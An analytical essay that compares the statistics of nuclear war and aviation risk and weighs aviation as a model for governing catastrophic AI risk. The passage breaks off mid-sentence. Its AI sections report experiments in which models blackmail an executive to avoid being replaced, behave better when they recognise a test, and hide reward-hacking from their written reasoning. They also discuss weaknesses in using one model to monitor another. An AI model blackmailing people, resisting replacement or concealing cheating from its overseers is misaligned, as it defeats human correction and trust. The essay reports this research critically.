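Suppose that accidents to US airliners kill 50 people a year. That is roughly ten times the average from 2010 to 2025, so it makes the airlines look worse than they are. The expected loss from a catastrophe is its yearly probability, p, multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A catastrophe that kills ten million people has the same expected loss as the airlines when

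p × 10,000,000 = 50

so p is 0.000005, or 5 in a million. That is one catastrophe every 200,000 years. Adding about 300 deaths a year from private flying raises the figure only to 35 in a million.

Eighty-one years without a nuclear war can't show that the risk is anywhere near that low. If the risk is p every year, the chance of n years without a war is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, because a higher risk would have produced at least one war more than 95% of the time. That value is close to 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 81 years it is about 3.7%, so by this standard the record rules out only yearly risks above about 3.7%.

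A yearly risk of 3.7% would mean an expected loss of 370,000 lives a year, or 7,400 times the airline figure. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is below 5 in a million would take 600,000 years without a nuclear war (3/0.000005), about twice as long as our species has existed. US airlines make more than seven million flights a year, so one year without a fatal accident is enough to show that their risk is below about one in two million per flight.

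Counting the 81 years as about 30,000 days doesn't lower the limit on annual risk, because the limit on daily risk still adds up to 3.7% a year.

The true yearly risk could be far below the 3.7% upper limit. The chance of 81 years of peace would be 44% if the yearly risk were 1%, 92% if it were 0.1%, and 99.96% if it were 5 in a million. The record is therefore some evidence against a 1% risk, but it barely helps distinguish between the two lower risks, even though their expected losses are 10,000 and 50 deaths a year.

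People who want a best guess sometimes use Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary year with a war and one without. This gives 1/83, or 1.2% a year, but the estimate comes almost entirely from the imaginary war. Peter and Josh, two commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, point out a related problem with treating every outcome as equally likely when starting from ignorance. Someone who divides "the war stays contained" into five outcomes will make a large nuclear war look much less likely than someone who counts it as a single outcome.

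### If the risk changes from year to year

The rule of three assumes that the risk is the same every year, which is false for nuclear war. If the risk varies, the chance of no war is roughly e^(−S), where S is the sum of the yearly risks. That chance falls to 5% when S is about 3. The record since 1945 therefore gives an upper limit on the total risk but doesn't show how that risk was spread over the years.

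Much of the total risk of nuclear war since 1945 may have come from a few weeks. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, cites President Kennedy's guess that the Cuban missile crisis had a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. If Kennedy was right and the risk in every other year was 0.1%, there would still be about a 62% chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without a nuclear war. The average risk would be about 0.5% a year, which is five times the risk in an ordinary year and far below the risk in 1962.

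The average could mislead in the same way today. Bunn also cites a 2022 estimate by US agencies that there was a 50% chance Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Using one weapon is not a catastrophe as defined here, but the estimate shows how far the danger can rise within months.

The early years deserve less weight too. The Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949, and a nuclear war could hardly have killed ten million people before the early 1950s. Leaving out the first ten years raises the limit from 3.7% to 4.2%. These corrections mostly make the record less informative than the simple rule suggests, and none of them helps show that the risk is as low as 5 in a million.

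### What forecasters think

Since the record can't settle the question, researchers have asked people to judge. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of specialists, by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. Respondents estimated the probability that by 2045 one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people within five years, which is almost exactly this report's definition of a catastrophe.

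The survey covered 110 specialists in nuclear policy, 41 "superforecasters", who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the US public. The specialists and superforecasters answered between March and May 2024. In the table, the answers are spread evenly over 21 years and a catastrophe is assumed to kill exactly ten million people.

| Group | Median chance by 2045 | Middle half of answers | Expected deaths a year (median) | Expected deaths a year (middle half) |
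|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 24,000 | 4,800 to 97,000 |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 4,800 | 700 to 11,000 |
| US public | 10% | 1% to 35% | 50,000 | 4,800 to 200,000 |

The expected loss matches the airlines' 50 deaths a year only if the chance of a catastrophe by 2045 is about one in 9,500. Even the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters was about 14 times as high. The US government isn't responsible for all of this risk, because the respondents spread it fairly evenly among five conflicts, including one between India and Pakistan. But a fifth of the expected loss implied by the superforecasters' median estimate is still nearly 1,000 deaths a year.

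The specialists' higher numbers may be inflated, because people who worry about nuclear war are more likely to make a career of studying it, and those who worry most may be more willing to spend hours on a survey. The researchers emailed 514 specialists directly, and 110 people finished the first survey. The superforecasters have better records, but mostly on questions that resolved within six months.

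Other estimates fall in a similar range. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, put the risk of a full-scale nuclear war at around 3% over the next hundred years and cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 5%, which work out to about 0.03% and 0.05% a year. They also cite an average of forecasts, compiled by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez, that puts the risk of war between the United States and Russia at 0.38% a year. After the invasion of Ukraine, a team of experienced forecasters put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%, according to Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*. Forecasters read each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had made their estimates independently.

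The size of the war is at least as uncertain as its probability. In a 2022 tournament, 88 superforecasters gave a median chance of 4% that nuclear weapons would reduce the world's population by at least 10% by the end of 2100. That is about 0.05% a year for a war that kills about 800 million people, or roughly 400,000 expected deaths a year. In the 2024 survey, superforecasters gave about the same yearly chance for a threshold of only ten million deaths. Either they think almost any war that kills ten million people would go on to kill hundreds of millions, or their answers don't depend much on the size of the disaster. The second seems more likely. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Scouras (2019) also calls both the likelihood and the consequences highly uncertain, partly because smoke from burning cities might cool the climate and ruin harvests.

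### Whether the numbers are too speculative

Many people will object that a guess multiplied by ten million is still a guess. Beres (2026), in *The difficulty of predicting a nuclear war*, says nobody can predict a nuclear war scientifically, because probabilities must be based on how often similar events have happened. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) makes the narrower point that forecasters improve by checking their predictions against results, and the world has had too few nuclear crises for that. Argument doesn't seem to fix the problem. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament debated existential risks for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side materially changed the other's views.

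These are good reasons not to trust the difference between 1% and 5%. They are much weaker reasons to think that nuclear war is a smaller danger than airline accidents, because the superforecasters' median would have to be nearly a hundred times too high. Even if a skeptic thinks there is only a 10% chance that the superforecasters are about right and a 90% chance that the risk is zero, the expected loss is still 480 deaths a year, almost ten times the airline figure. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that, for decisions about government spending, the estimates needn't be accurate as long as the risk is above some fairly low level.

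This reasoning can go badly wrong, because anyone can invent a disaster so large that even a tiny probability makes it outweigh every real problem. Nuclear war is different because the warheads exist, officers practice launching them, and warning systems have falsely reported attacks. Beres's rule would also forbid the FAA from estimating the probability that a new aircraft will fail, since no one has flown it yet.

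Governments seem to give rare enormous losses less weight than this arithmetic suggests, even when the odds are based on solid science. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, calculated the value of a life implied by US spending on asteroid defense. She assumed that about $3 billion had halved the risk of an asteroid strike that could wipe out the US population. By her figures, the government was spending about $0.75 million per life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark she used.

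Her calculation overstates the gap. About 40% of the risk she uses comes from smaller asteroids that would destroy a city, but she assumes that any one of them hitting the United States would kill everyone in the country. Leaving them out raises the figure to about $1.2 million, still only a sixth of the benchmark. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a government can undervalue a rare risk even when it doesn't doubt the forecast.

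### Whether near misses improve the estimate

Near misses seem to offer a way to estimate the risk of nuclear war, since there have been many more of them than nuclear wars. The engineer Martin Hellman tried this in 2008. He counted one crisis like the Cuban missile crisis in fifty years, or 2% a year. He judged that such a crisis had a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that such use had a 10% to 50% chance of leading to full-scale war. Multiplying the three numbers gives a risk of full-scale war between 0.02% and 0.5% a year.

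This shows which parts of the estimate rest on evidence. Only one historical case supports the 2%, and the other two numbers are judgments.

Counting more near misses would not by itself lower the limit of 3.7%. Suppose there were m near misses in n years and none became a war. They happened at a rate of m/n a year, and by the rule of three each had at most about a 3/m chance of becoming a war. Multiplying these gives

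(m/n) × (3/m) = 3/n

which is the limit the years of peace gave without any near misses. Finding twenty more false alarms in the archives would make near misses look more common and each one look less dangerous, and the two effects would cancel out.

The details of each near miss add information about the risk of a catastrophe. A near miss that got through three of four barriers should raise the estimated risk, and one that the first barrier stopped as intended might lower it. The risk is easier to estimate in aviation because some near misses become accidents, so analysts can measure how often that happens.

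Even a nuclear explosion would be hard to interpret. Williams and colleagues asked people how an accidental detonation before 2030 would change their forecasts of a catastrophe. About half of the specialists would raise their forecasts, but roughly 15% of all respondents would lower them, mostly because they thought the accident would frighten governments into acting.

### Whether survivors see a biased record

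If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count the years of peace. People who look back will therefore always find that humanity survived, however dangerous the past was. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the "anthropic shadow".

For a catastrophe that most people would survive, the bias is tiny. Let q be the chance of a war during some period and s the share of people who would survive it. The chance that a randomly chosen person at the end of the period would look back on an unbroken peace is

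(1 − q)/(1 − q + qs)

Suppose q, the true chance of peace, is 50%. A war that killed ten million of the three billion people alive in 1960 would leave 99.7% of them, so the result is 50.1%, almost the same as q. If only a fifth survived, the result would be 83%. If nobody survived, it would be 100% at any level of risk, so the record would be worthless as evidence.

The peace since 1945 is therefore fair evidence about wars that kill ten million people, but much weaker evidence about wars that could end civilization. Some philosophers reject the correction even for extinction, because they think human survival is itself evidence that the risk was low. The dispute hardly affects the comparison with aviation, because the gap between nuclear weapons and aviation is already large at ten million deaths.

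### Whether a small worst case is an achievement

Defenders of the aerospace record could say that the government helped limit the losses. A technology that can't cause a catastrophe is easy to manage, but it may have taken government action to keep aerospace that way.

From 1946 the government spent about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber, and in the 1950s it flew a working reactor on a modified B-36 to test the shielding. A fleet of such aircraft would have made every crash a possible radiation disaster. Kennedy canceled the program in 1961, but mainly because he doubted that it would soon produce a useful aircraft. In 1968, after the crash at Thule, the Air Force stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on alert. That is a better example of the government deliberately reducing catastrophic risk, because safety was a large part of the reason.

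The size of the market and of airports probably did more than any regulator to limit how many people an ordinary airliner carries, and therefore the loss from a crash. Airlines have never had much use for an aircraft that carries 5,000 people.

Applying the same idea to nuclear weapons would mean keeping so few that even the worst war could not kill ten million people. A few dozen warheads aimed at large cities might kill more than that, so the cuts would have to be far deeper than any treaty has required. Supporters of deterrence would object that the fear of an enormous war prevents one, and that smaller arsenals could make leaders more willing to fight. The aviation record can't help settle that dispute, because an aircraft doesn't become more likely to crash when it carries fewer people.

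### September 2001

The September 11 attacks are the best test of whether the size of an aircraft limits aviation losses. The hijackers killed 2,977 people, of whom only 246 were passengers and crew. Federal investigators later estimated that about 14,000 people might have died in the World Trade Center if both towers had been full. The four hijackings weren't independent either, since one group planned them all and exploited the same weakness, which was that crews had learned to cooperate with hijackers.

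The size of the aircraft was therefore the wrong limit on the death toll, which also depends on what the aircraft hits and whether somebody is aiming it. But the scale objection still holds with a larger limit, because it would take more than 3,000 attacks as deadly as September 11 to kill ten million people, and about 700 even at the investigators' higher figure.

Averages work less well once the September 11 attacks are counted. The attacks killed several times as many people as all the accidents to US airlines from then to the end of 2025. Spread over those 24 years, they add more than 120 deaths a year to an average of 50, which was already a generous estimate. With deliberate attacks included, aviation deaths look heavy-tailed, like war deaths, because one morning dominates the total. Clauset notes that the sizes of terrorist attacks also follow a power law. In 2013 he and Ryan Woodard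 estimated that the world had had an 11% to 35% chance of at least one attack as deadly as September 11 in the roughly forty years after 1968. The toll was therefore far higher than airline accidents would suggest, but it wasn't an outlier for terrorism.

It is harder to say where the indirect losses end. Hundreds of thousands of people died in the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq that followed the September 11 attacks. The hijackers didn't decide to start those wars, and it would be odd to count those deaths against aviation safety, but the reaction to an attack can kill many more people than the attack itself.

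Aviation security has the same statistical problem as nuclear peace. By the rule of three, 25 years without another attack of this kind show only that the yearly risk is below about 12%. The stronger cockpit doors required by the FAA and passengers' new readiness to fight back are better evidence that the risk is low. But the doors also created a new danger. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

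## Whether the aerospace comparison holds for catastrophic AI risk

Frontier AI is a young technology whose failures still surprise its developers, and nobody has a complete theory of how it works. Much the same was true of flying in 1903. People who compare the two hope that AI can become safe the way flying did, through decades of trial, error and oversight. That depends on whether AI meets the conditions that made this method work for aircraft.

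### The Wright brothers

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, has offered the Wright brothers as an example of how to develop something that might cause a catastrophe. The catastrophe they risked was dying in a crash, as the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal had in 1896 after many successful flights. News of his death helped interest the Wrights in flight.

The Wright brothers decided that control was the main problem, so they worked on gliders for years before they added an engine. Sometimes they flew a glider from the ground like a kite. When they went up in it, they stayed low, over soft sand. The published tables of aerodynamic data turned out to be wrong, so they built a wind tunnel and made their own measurements. Their better-funded rival Samuel Langley put power ahead of control, and his last machine crashed into the water.

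Crawford doesn't claim that the same approach would work for AI. He also points out that the approach didn't make the Wrights safe. In 1908 Orville crashed during a demonstration flight, badly injuring himself and killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge.

The Wrights' story supports trial and error less than it seems to, because they learned most of what they needed without risking a powered airplane. The equivalent for AI would be to experiment on small models, or on large ones cut off from the internet. A wing in a wind tunnel obeys the same physics as a wing in the sky, and engineers know roughly how to correct for its size. But nobody can reliably predict a large model's behavior from a small one's, and the small one may lack the abilities that would make the large one dangerous.

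Another argument for the comparison is that other industries have also become safer under regulation. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* looks for risk-management methods that aviation shares with nuclear energy, food and pharmaceuticals. If the same methods work in four different industries, their success can't depend entirely on what is peculiar to jetliners. The argument's weakness is that society can survive the usual failures in all four, as when a bad drug harms some patients before regulators withdraw it.

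### Betting everything

In his 2023 essay *Kelly Bets on Civilization*, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that people have often been too cautious about new technology, and that opposition to nuclear power did harm. He thinks technology has generally been a good bet because technologies other than AI fail in limited ways and people can try again. But an AI far more capable than any human might fail in a way that leaves nobody to try again.

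The title refers to the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much of their money gamblers should stake. If they win an even-money bet with probability p, they should stake a share of 2p − 1, which is 20% when the chance of winning is 60%. Gamblers who staked everything ten times in a row at those odds would on average finish with about six times their starting money, but they would have a 99.4% chance of finishing with nothing. Alexander argues that developing a technology that could destroy the world means staking everything, however good the odds.

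Nuclear weapons are an obvious exception to his claim about other technologies. Critics also reply that developers release AI systems one after another rather than making a single bet, so they could slow down if the results got worse, as the Kelly criterion recommends. This is a good reply as long as no single release puts everything at risk and developers see the results of each release before the next. Not building AI could also be a risk, if AI would have helped prevent some other disaster.

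The formula doesn't help decide how much risk is acceptable. It maximizes the average logarithm of the gambler's wealth, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so taken literally it would forbid any project with any chance of total ruin, even one in a trillion. Alexander gives a good reason not to assume that AI will turn out well just because earlier technologies did, but his argument doesn't settle whether the chance of disaster is closer to one in a million or one in ten.

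### Yudkowsky and Soares on taking danger seriously

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses aerospace to show how low the AI companies' standards are. NASA allows a crewed launch at most a 1-in-270 chance of killing its volunteer crew. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization at 10% to 25%. That is 27 to 68 times NASA's limit, and most of the people at risk haven't volunteered. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since NASA's is for one mission and Amodei's is for the whole development of AI, but that difference hardly makes Amodei's less alarming.

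They also praise the physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the first atomic bomb. Some of his colleagues worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Compton is supposed to have decided to leave the project if the chance was higher than three in a million. That figure comes from an interview published in 1959, and Hans Bethe, who did some of the calculations, later insisted that ignition had been impossible. The physicists could do the calculation because they understood the relevant physics well, but no comparable theory exists for AI.

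Yudkowsky and Soares overstate how well aviation responds to warning signs. They write that serious engineers treat oddities as "big deals", but NASA did not treat eroded O-rings that way. Their own example is the accident report on a Southwest Airlines flight in April 2018, when a cracked fan blade broke off an engine and a passenger died. The report is as thorough as they suggest, but it also mentions that another blade had cracked and broken off in a similar way in August 2016. The FAA had proposed inspections after that accident but hadn't yet ordered them when the passenger died.

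They disagree with Crawford's approach mainly because they think no amount of careful engineering would let anyone build such an AI safely with current methods. Their reasons are that developers grow these systems without understanding them and will get only one real attempt.

### Six conditions

| Condition | Airliners | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can society survive the first failure? | Yes. The worst accident killed 583 people | Yes for a crash or false alarm. A large war could kill hundreds of millions | Yes so far. Experts disagree about future systems |
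| Do failures happen independently? | Mostly, although a design fault can affect a whole model | Partly. One false warning could lead to the launch of many weapons | Often not. Copies share faults, and different models make many of the same mistakes |
| Do designs stay stable long enough to learn from? | Yes, for decades | Fairly stable, but with little experience of extreme conditions | No. Developers replace models within months |
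| Can investigators find the fault? | Usually, from wreckage and recorders | Often in the hardware, but secrecy slows learning | They can see what a model did, but often not why |
| Might the system act against its overseers? | No, although a pilot or hijacker might | No, although a person in the chain of command might | Some models have done so in tests |
| Can someone ground the fleet? | Yes, within hours | A government can take its own off alert, but not a rival's | Yes on a company's own computers. No once others have copies |

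### Surviving the first failure

According to Higgins in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, about 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents since powered flight began. They died over more than a century, in thousands of separate accidents, and investigators could learn from each one before the next. A single catastrophe that killed ten million people would cause about 54 times as many deaths at once.

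People worry mostly about two kinds of catastrophic AI failure. Someone might use an AI system to do enormous harm, for example by making a new pathogen, or a very capable system might pursue its own aims and overpower the people trying to stop it. Nothing like either has happened, so the evidence consists of arguments and experiments.

Humanity could learn from an AI catastrophe that killed ten million people, because more than 99.8% of people would survive, with strong reason to change how they handled AI, but it could not learn from its own extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first serious failure to cause extinction. More optimistic people expect AI to improve gradually, so that the first systems to act against their users will be too weak to do much damage. This is probably the most important disagreement about whether the aviation comparison holds, and the aviation record cannot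 settle it.

### Faults that many systems share

Each airliner has its own wear and crew, but every copy of an AI model has the same weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites a mathematical analysis of the extreme case, in which institutions that use the same model make perfectly correlated errors. In practice, copies get different questions and their answers are partly random, so they don't all fail together. But a trick that gets around one copy's safeguards will usually work on the others.

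Buying models from several companies helps less than it should, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-choice question, they would have agreed a third of the time. Mistakes were more alike among models from the same company and among larger models. Counting companies therefore overstates the number of independent checks, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also argues.

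One of the main proposals for controlling AI is to have one model check another, but this is less effective if the models make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Different models failed the same tests far more often than expected by chance, and taking a majority vote among five of them improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent. A model reviewing code may therefore miss the security flaws that a similar model tends to miss when writing it.

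Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, objects that such findings depend on what counts as independence. Models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are harder. Suppose two models each get 20% of the questions wrong. If their mistakes were independent across the whole set, both would be wrong on 4% of the questions. But if all their mistakes are on the harder half, where each is wrong 40% of the time, both will be wrong on 8% of the whole set, even though their mistakes are independent within that half.

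He is right that agreement doesn't prove the models share a flaw, but for safety it hardly matters why they fail together. If two models guard something dangerous, they will both miss a problem 8% of the time. All four engines of the British Airways 747 stopped because of volcanic ash, not because they shared a flaw.

### Designs that change within months

Airliners became reliable partly because their designs changed slowly. AI developers compete to replace their own models with new ones, so by the time outsiders understand how a model fails, the company may have withdrawn it. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), auditing AI systems before release is difficult because they keep changing. Experts also agree less about what to measure in an AI system than about what makes an aircraft airworthy.

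But AI systems accumulate experience quickly. OpenAI said in July 2025 that people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion requests a day, about 350 times the number of flights US airlines make in a year. A fault that occurs once in a million uses would appear thousands of times a day, so developers could find it long before they replaced the model.

This is an advantage over aviation for finding common faults. It helps much less with catastrophic ones, because people asking for recipes or help with code don't put the model in a position to cause a catastrophe. Experience with one model is also a poor guide to what the next will do when it has new abilities and more freedom to act without supervision.

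*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) reports that aviation's certification experts have acknowledged that their existing methods break down for AI systems on aircraft. It proposes applying aviation's standards to the documents that specify how an AI should behave, because a document stays the same until someone edits it. Certified aviation software comes with a statement of the conditions under which its approval is valid, but none of the AI documents in the study specified what change would make it out of date. Five AI models scored the documents, but they came from only two model families, so their scores may not be fully independent. The proposal seems sensible, but a good document doesn't ensure that the AI system follows it.

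### Finding the cause

After the Southwest accident, metallurgists found that the crack had started in the root of the blade, near where engineers had predicted the highest stress. The blade had flown 32,636 cycles (roughly flights). Inspectors knew what to look for in other engines of the same type, and between May 2017 and August 2019 they found 15 more cracked blades, which had flown an average of about 33,000 cycles. So they could work out when to inspect a blade before it failed.

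An AI model has no equivalent of a crack in an airframe. Researchers can find some patterns inside a model that correspond to particular ideas, but they can't inspect the whole model and confirm that it has no dangerous tendencies. When a model does something harmful, its developers usually retrain it and check whether the behavior stops, often without knowing what caused it.

In other ways an AI failure is easier to investigate than a crash. Developers can keep a complete record of what a model read and wrote, and they can run an identical copy through the same situation many times with small changes, which the NTSB can't do with an airplane that has crashed. Repeating a failure shows when it happens, but developers also need to know that it won't happen in situations nobody has tried.

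### Systems that can tell they are being tested

The 737 MAX's MCAS software counteracted the pilots' inputs, but it had no aim of its own. The same faulty sensor reading would have produced the same response in a simulator, so testing could have found the problem. One reader of Crawford's essay imagined a much worse case, in which airplanes would "decide" to fly safely until people had invented the jet engine, and then all crash at once. No amount of service experience would reveal that danger in advance.

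There is some evidence that AI models can behave differently when they think they are being tested. *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment Anthropic published in June 2025, gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at an invented firm. In one version, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Another version asked the model to consider whether the situation was real. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was a test. The International AI Safety Report, published by a group of experts in February 2026, said it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

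Anthropic designed the situation to leave few other options and said it had seen no such behavior in real use, so the 96% doesn't predict how often a model would blackmail someone at an actual firm. Skeptics also argue that AI is a normal technology, citing the fact that the systems people actually use haven't tried to gain power, though some earlier theories predicted they would. That is reasonable evidence about current systems, but much weaker evidence about a system that would have a reason to wait before seeking power.

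The difference between 55% and 6.5% matters more for the comparison with aviation. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1% of real jobs but recognizes 90% of tests and behaves well in those. Testers would measure a rate of 0.1%, and running a million more tests would make them more confident in that figure without correcting it.

### Grounding the fleet

On Friday, November 13, 2026, the FAA halted departures across the United States for about four hours because communications failed at its control centers. More than 10,000 flights were delayed and about 5,000 canceled, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). Homeland Security News Wire's *When the Skies Stop* (2026) explains that aircraft already in the air could continue to their destinations or divert. More than 3,500 of them landed safely, according to *Look to the Skies*,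 an essay on aviation as a model for governing AI.

The FAA could do this because an airplane on the ground is safe and because controllers had already planned how to land everyone without their usual equipment. An AI company can switch off a model on its own computers even faster. In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing a version of ChatGPT three days after releasing it because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. But if AI systems come to manage hospital records or run parts of the electricity grid, switching them off could interrupt important work, so someone will need to have planned how to do it safely.

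No company can recall a model once other people have its weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 for anyone to download. A thief could also run a stolen model, and a model that copied itself to another computer could keep running there.

The power to ground something doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it, as the FAA's delay in grounding the 737 MAX showed. An AI company would have to decide whether to withdraw its own most profitable product, possibly while a competitor kept selling one just like it.

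### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear weapons might seem a better guide to catastrophic AI risk than aviation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of them justify the comparison by the size of the possible harm, the civilian and military uses of both technologies, or the rivalry between great powers, none of which applies to airliners.

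AI also differs greatly from nuclear weapons. Limiting a nuclear arsenal takes little away from ordinary life, because the weapons are built to destroy and nobody makes money by using them, but limiting AI would take away products people use every day. A country that wins a race to build an uncontrollable AI might be among its first victims, whereas the winner of a nuclear arms race controls the weapons it gets. Rivals therefore have more reason to cooperate on preventing AI accidents than they had to cooperate on limiting bombs, if they believe the danger is real. An AI accident is more like a reactor meltdown than a bomb, because both are accidents that nobody wants.

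Private companies are developing frontier AI, whereas states have owned nuclear weapons from the start. More than 60 specialists discussed the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons in Washington in February 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) sums up their conclusion as "informative and incomplete". The paper contrasts the Manhattan Project's cost of less than $50 billion with more than $400 billion of investment in AI data centers. The participants also noted that everyone knows what a nuclear weapon does, while the risks from AI are uncertain and changing. Governments could still take over AI development, but that would remove only the difference in ownership.

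Making a nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and need large plants to produce, so inspectors have something to count. Anyone can copy software almost for free, so several of the works that Hatz reviewed propose controlling the advanced chips that AI needs, since only a few companies make them. According to one of them, verifying limits on chips could be about as manageable as verifying nuclear treaties, if governments prepare for it. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and controlling them does little about a model whose weights are already public.

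Hatz accepts most of these differences but still defends the comparison. She argues that nuclear history offers useful concepts, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and provides warnings about what won't work. One warning comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead, and rivals may likewise reject AI agreements that lock in one country's advantage. Another warning comes from the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies infiltrated. A company that plans to stay ahead through secrecy and do its safety research at the last moment may similarly have much less time than it expects.

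These are good uses of history, but they give the comparison a smaller role than its supporters often want. If a nuclear policy counts as a lesson whether or not it would work for AI, then nothing could show that the comparison is wrong. Comparisons with nuclear weapons and aviation are good sources of questions about AI, but the answers still have to come from evidence about AI.

### Which AI harms are like plane crashes

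Aviation is a good guide to AI failures that are frequent and recoverable, such as bad medical advice, faulty code and mistakes by customer service systems. Each failure harms a limited number of people, they happen often enough to count, and developers can fix the model afterward. Companies could investigate these failures and share what they learn, as airlines do.

The aerospace record is a partial guide to AI failures that affect many systems at once. If thousands of firms relied on one model and it made the same mistake everywhere, each loss might be recoverable but the total could be enormous. Aviation regulators have some experience with shared faults from grounding whole fleets. Airlines can avoid such a fault by switching to another aircraft, but firms that switch to another AI model may find that it makes many of the same mistakes.

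If someone uses AI as a weapon, September 11 is a more relevant comparison than the aerospace accident record, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness.

Aviation is least useful as a model for failures with no recovery, because it learns mainly from accidents, which requires survivors and a second attempt. Some of its practices don't depend on accidents, such as designing for the failure of any single part and having outsiders check the work. These would probably reduce the risk of an unrecoverable failure, but nobody could use the airline record to estimate by how much.

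### Small failures as warnings

Defenders of the comparison can reply that disasters seldom come without warning. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves write that catastrophic failures often consist of minor malfunctions that combine in the wrong way. If so, developers may be able to learn how a catastrophe would happen from the small failures of today's AI, without waiting for one.

An AI that cheats on a programming task or deceives a tester in a harmless experiment may be showing a tendency that would be dangerous in a more capable system. Researchers can study that tendency now, at little risk.

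The number of small failures is a poor guide to the chance of a large one, though. Suppose AI caused 1,000 incidents a year that each killed at least one person, and the yearly number that killed at least x people was

1,000 × x^(−α)

An incident that killed ten million people would happen about once in 10,000 years if α were 1, and about once every three years if α were 0.5. These figures are invented. As with wars, data on small incidents can't show whether the same formula holds for incidents millions of times larger. Small failures are more useful as clues to the cause of a large one than for calculating its probability.

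AI developers may also remove a warning sign without fixing the underlying problem. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers described a model that cheated on programming tasks, and its written reasoning often showed that it was cheating. When they trained it not to write such reasoning, it kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer showed it. They advised developers not to train models' reasoning this way, at least for now, because reading it is one of the few ways to catch such behavior. Airlines don't have this problem, since replacing a cracked fan blade doesn't make the next crack harder to find.

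## What AI governance has borrowed from aviation, and how it has worked so far

People who want governments to oversee AI the way they oversee flying mostly propose four practices: approval before use, blame-free incident reporting, independent accident investigation, and outside audit. In December 2026, no federal law required any of them for frontier AI. Companies had promised to adopt some of them voluntarily, and several security incidents between July and September were an early test of that approach.

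### Approval before use

Before the FAA certifies a new aircraft design, it agrees with the manufacturer on which rules apply and how the company will show that the design meets each one. The company then spends years on analysis, ground tests and flight tests, and the FAA and its delegates at the company check the results.

No American AI company needs the federal government's permission to release a model. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026). The European Union will require checks on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from December 2027 at the earliest. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, object that companies will largely certify themselves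 and that the law does not quantify acceptable risk. They also doubt that ordinary test scores are enough, citing a finding that trivial wording changes make leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5–20% of the time.

The proposed certificate has two stages. First, a regulator publicly sets the highest failure rate it will accept and the conditions the system must cope with, such as glare or a scratched lens. Then the developer tests the system by sampling, without having to look inside the model. For each test image, the developer makes many slightly altered copies and records the AI's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. If those scores follow a bell curve, a standard formula gives the chance that an alteration would make the AI fail. The developer averages this chance over many images and adds a margin for sampling error.

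Their example is an automatic braking system that must recognize pedestrians. They borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, but they don't certify a real system, and the arithmetic is discouraging. They calculate the margin of error with a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. To be 99% confident that the true failure rate is no more than one in a billion above the measured one, a developer would need

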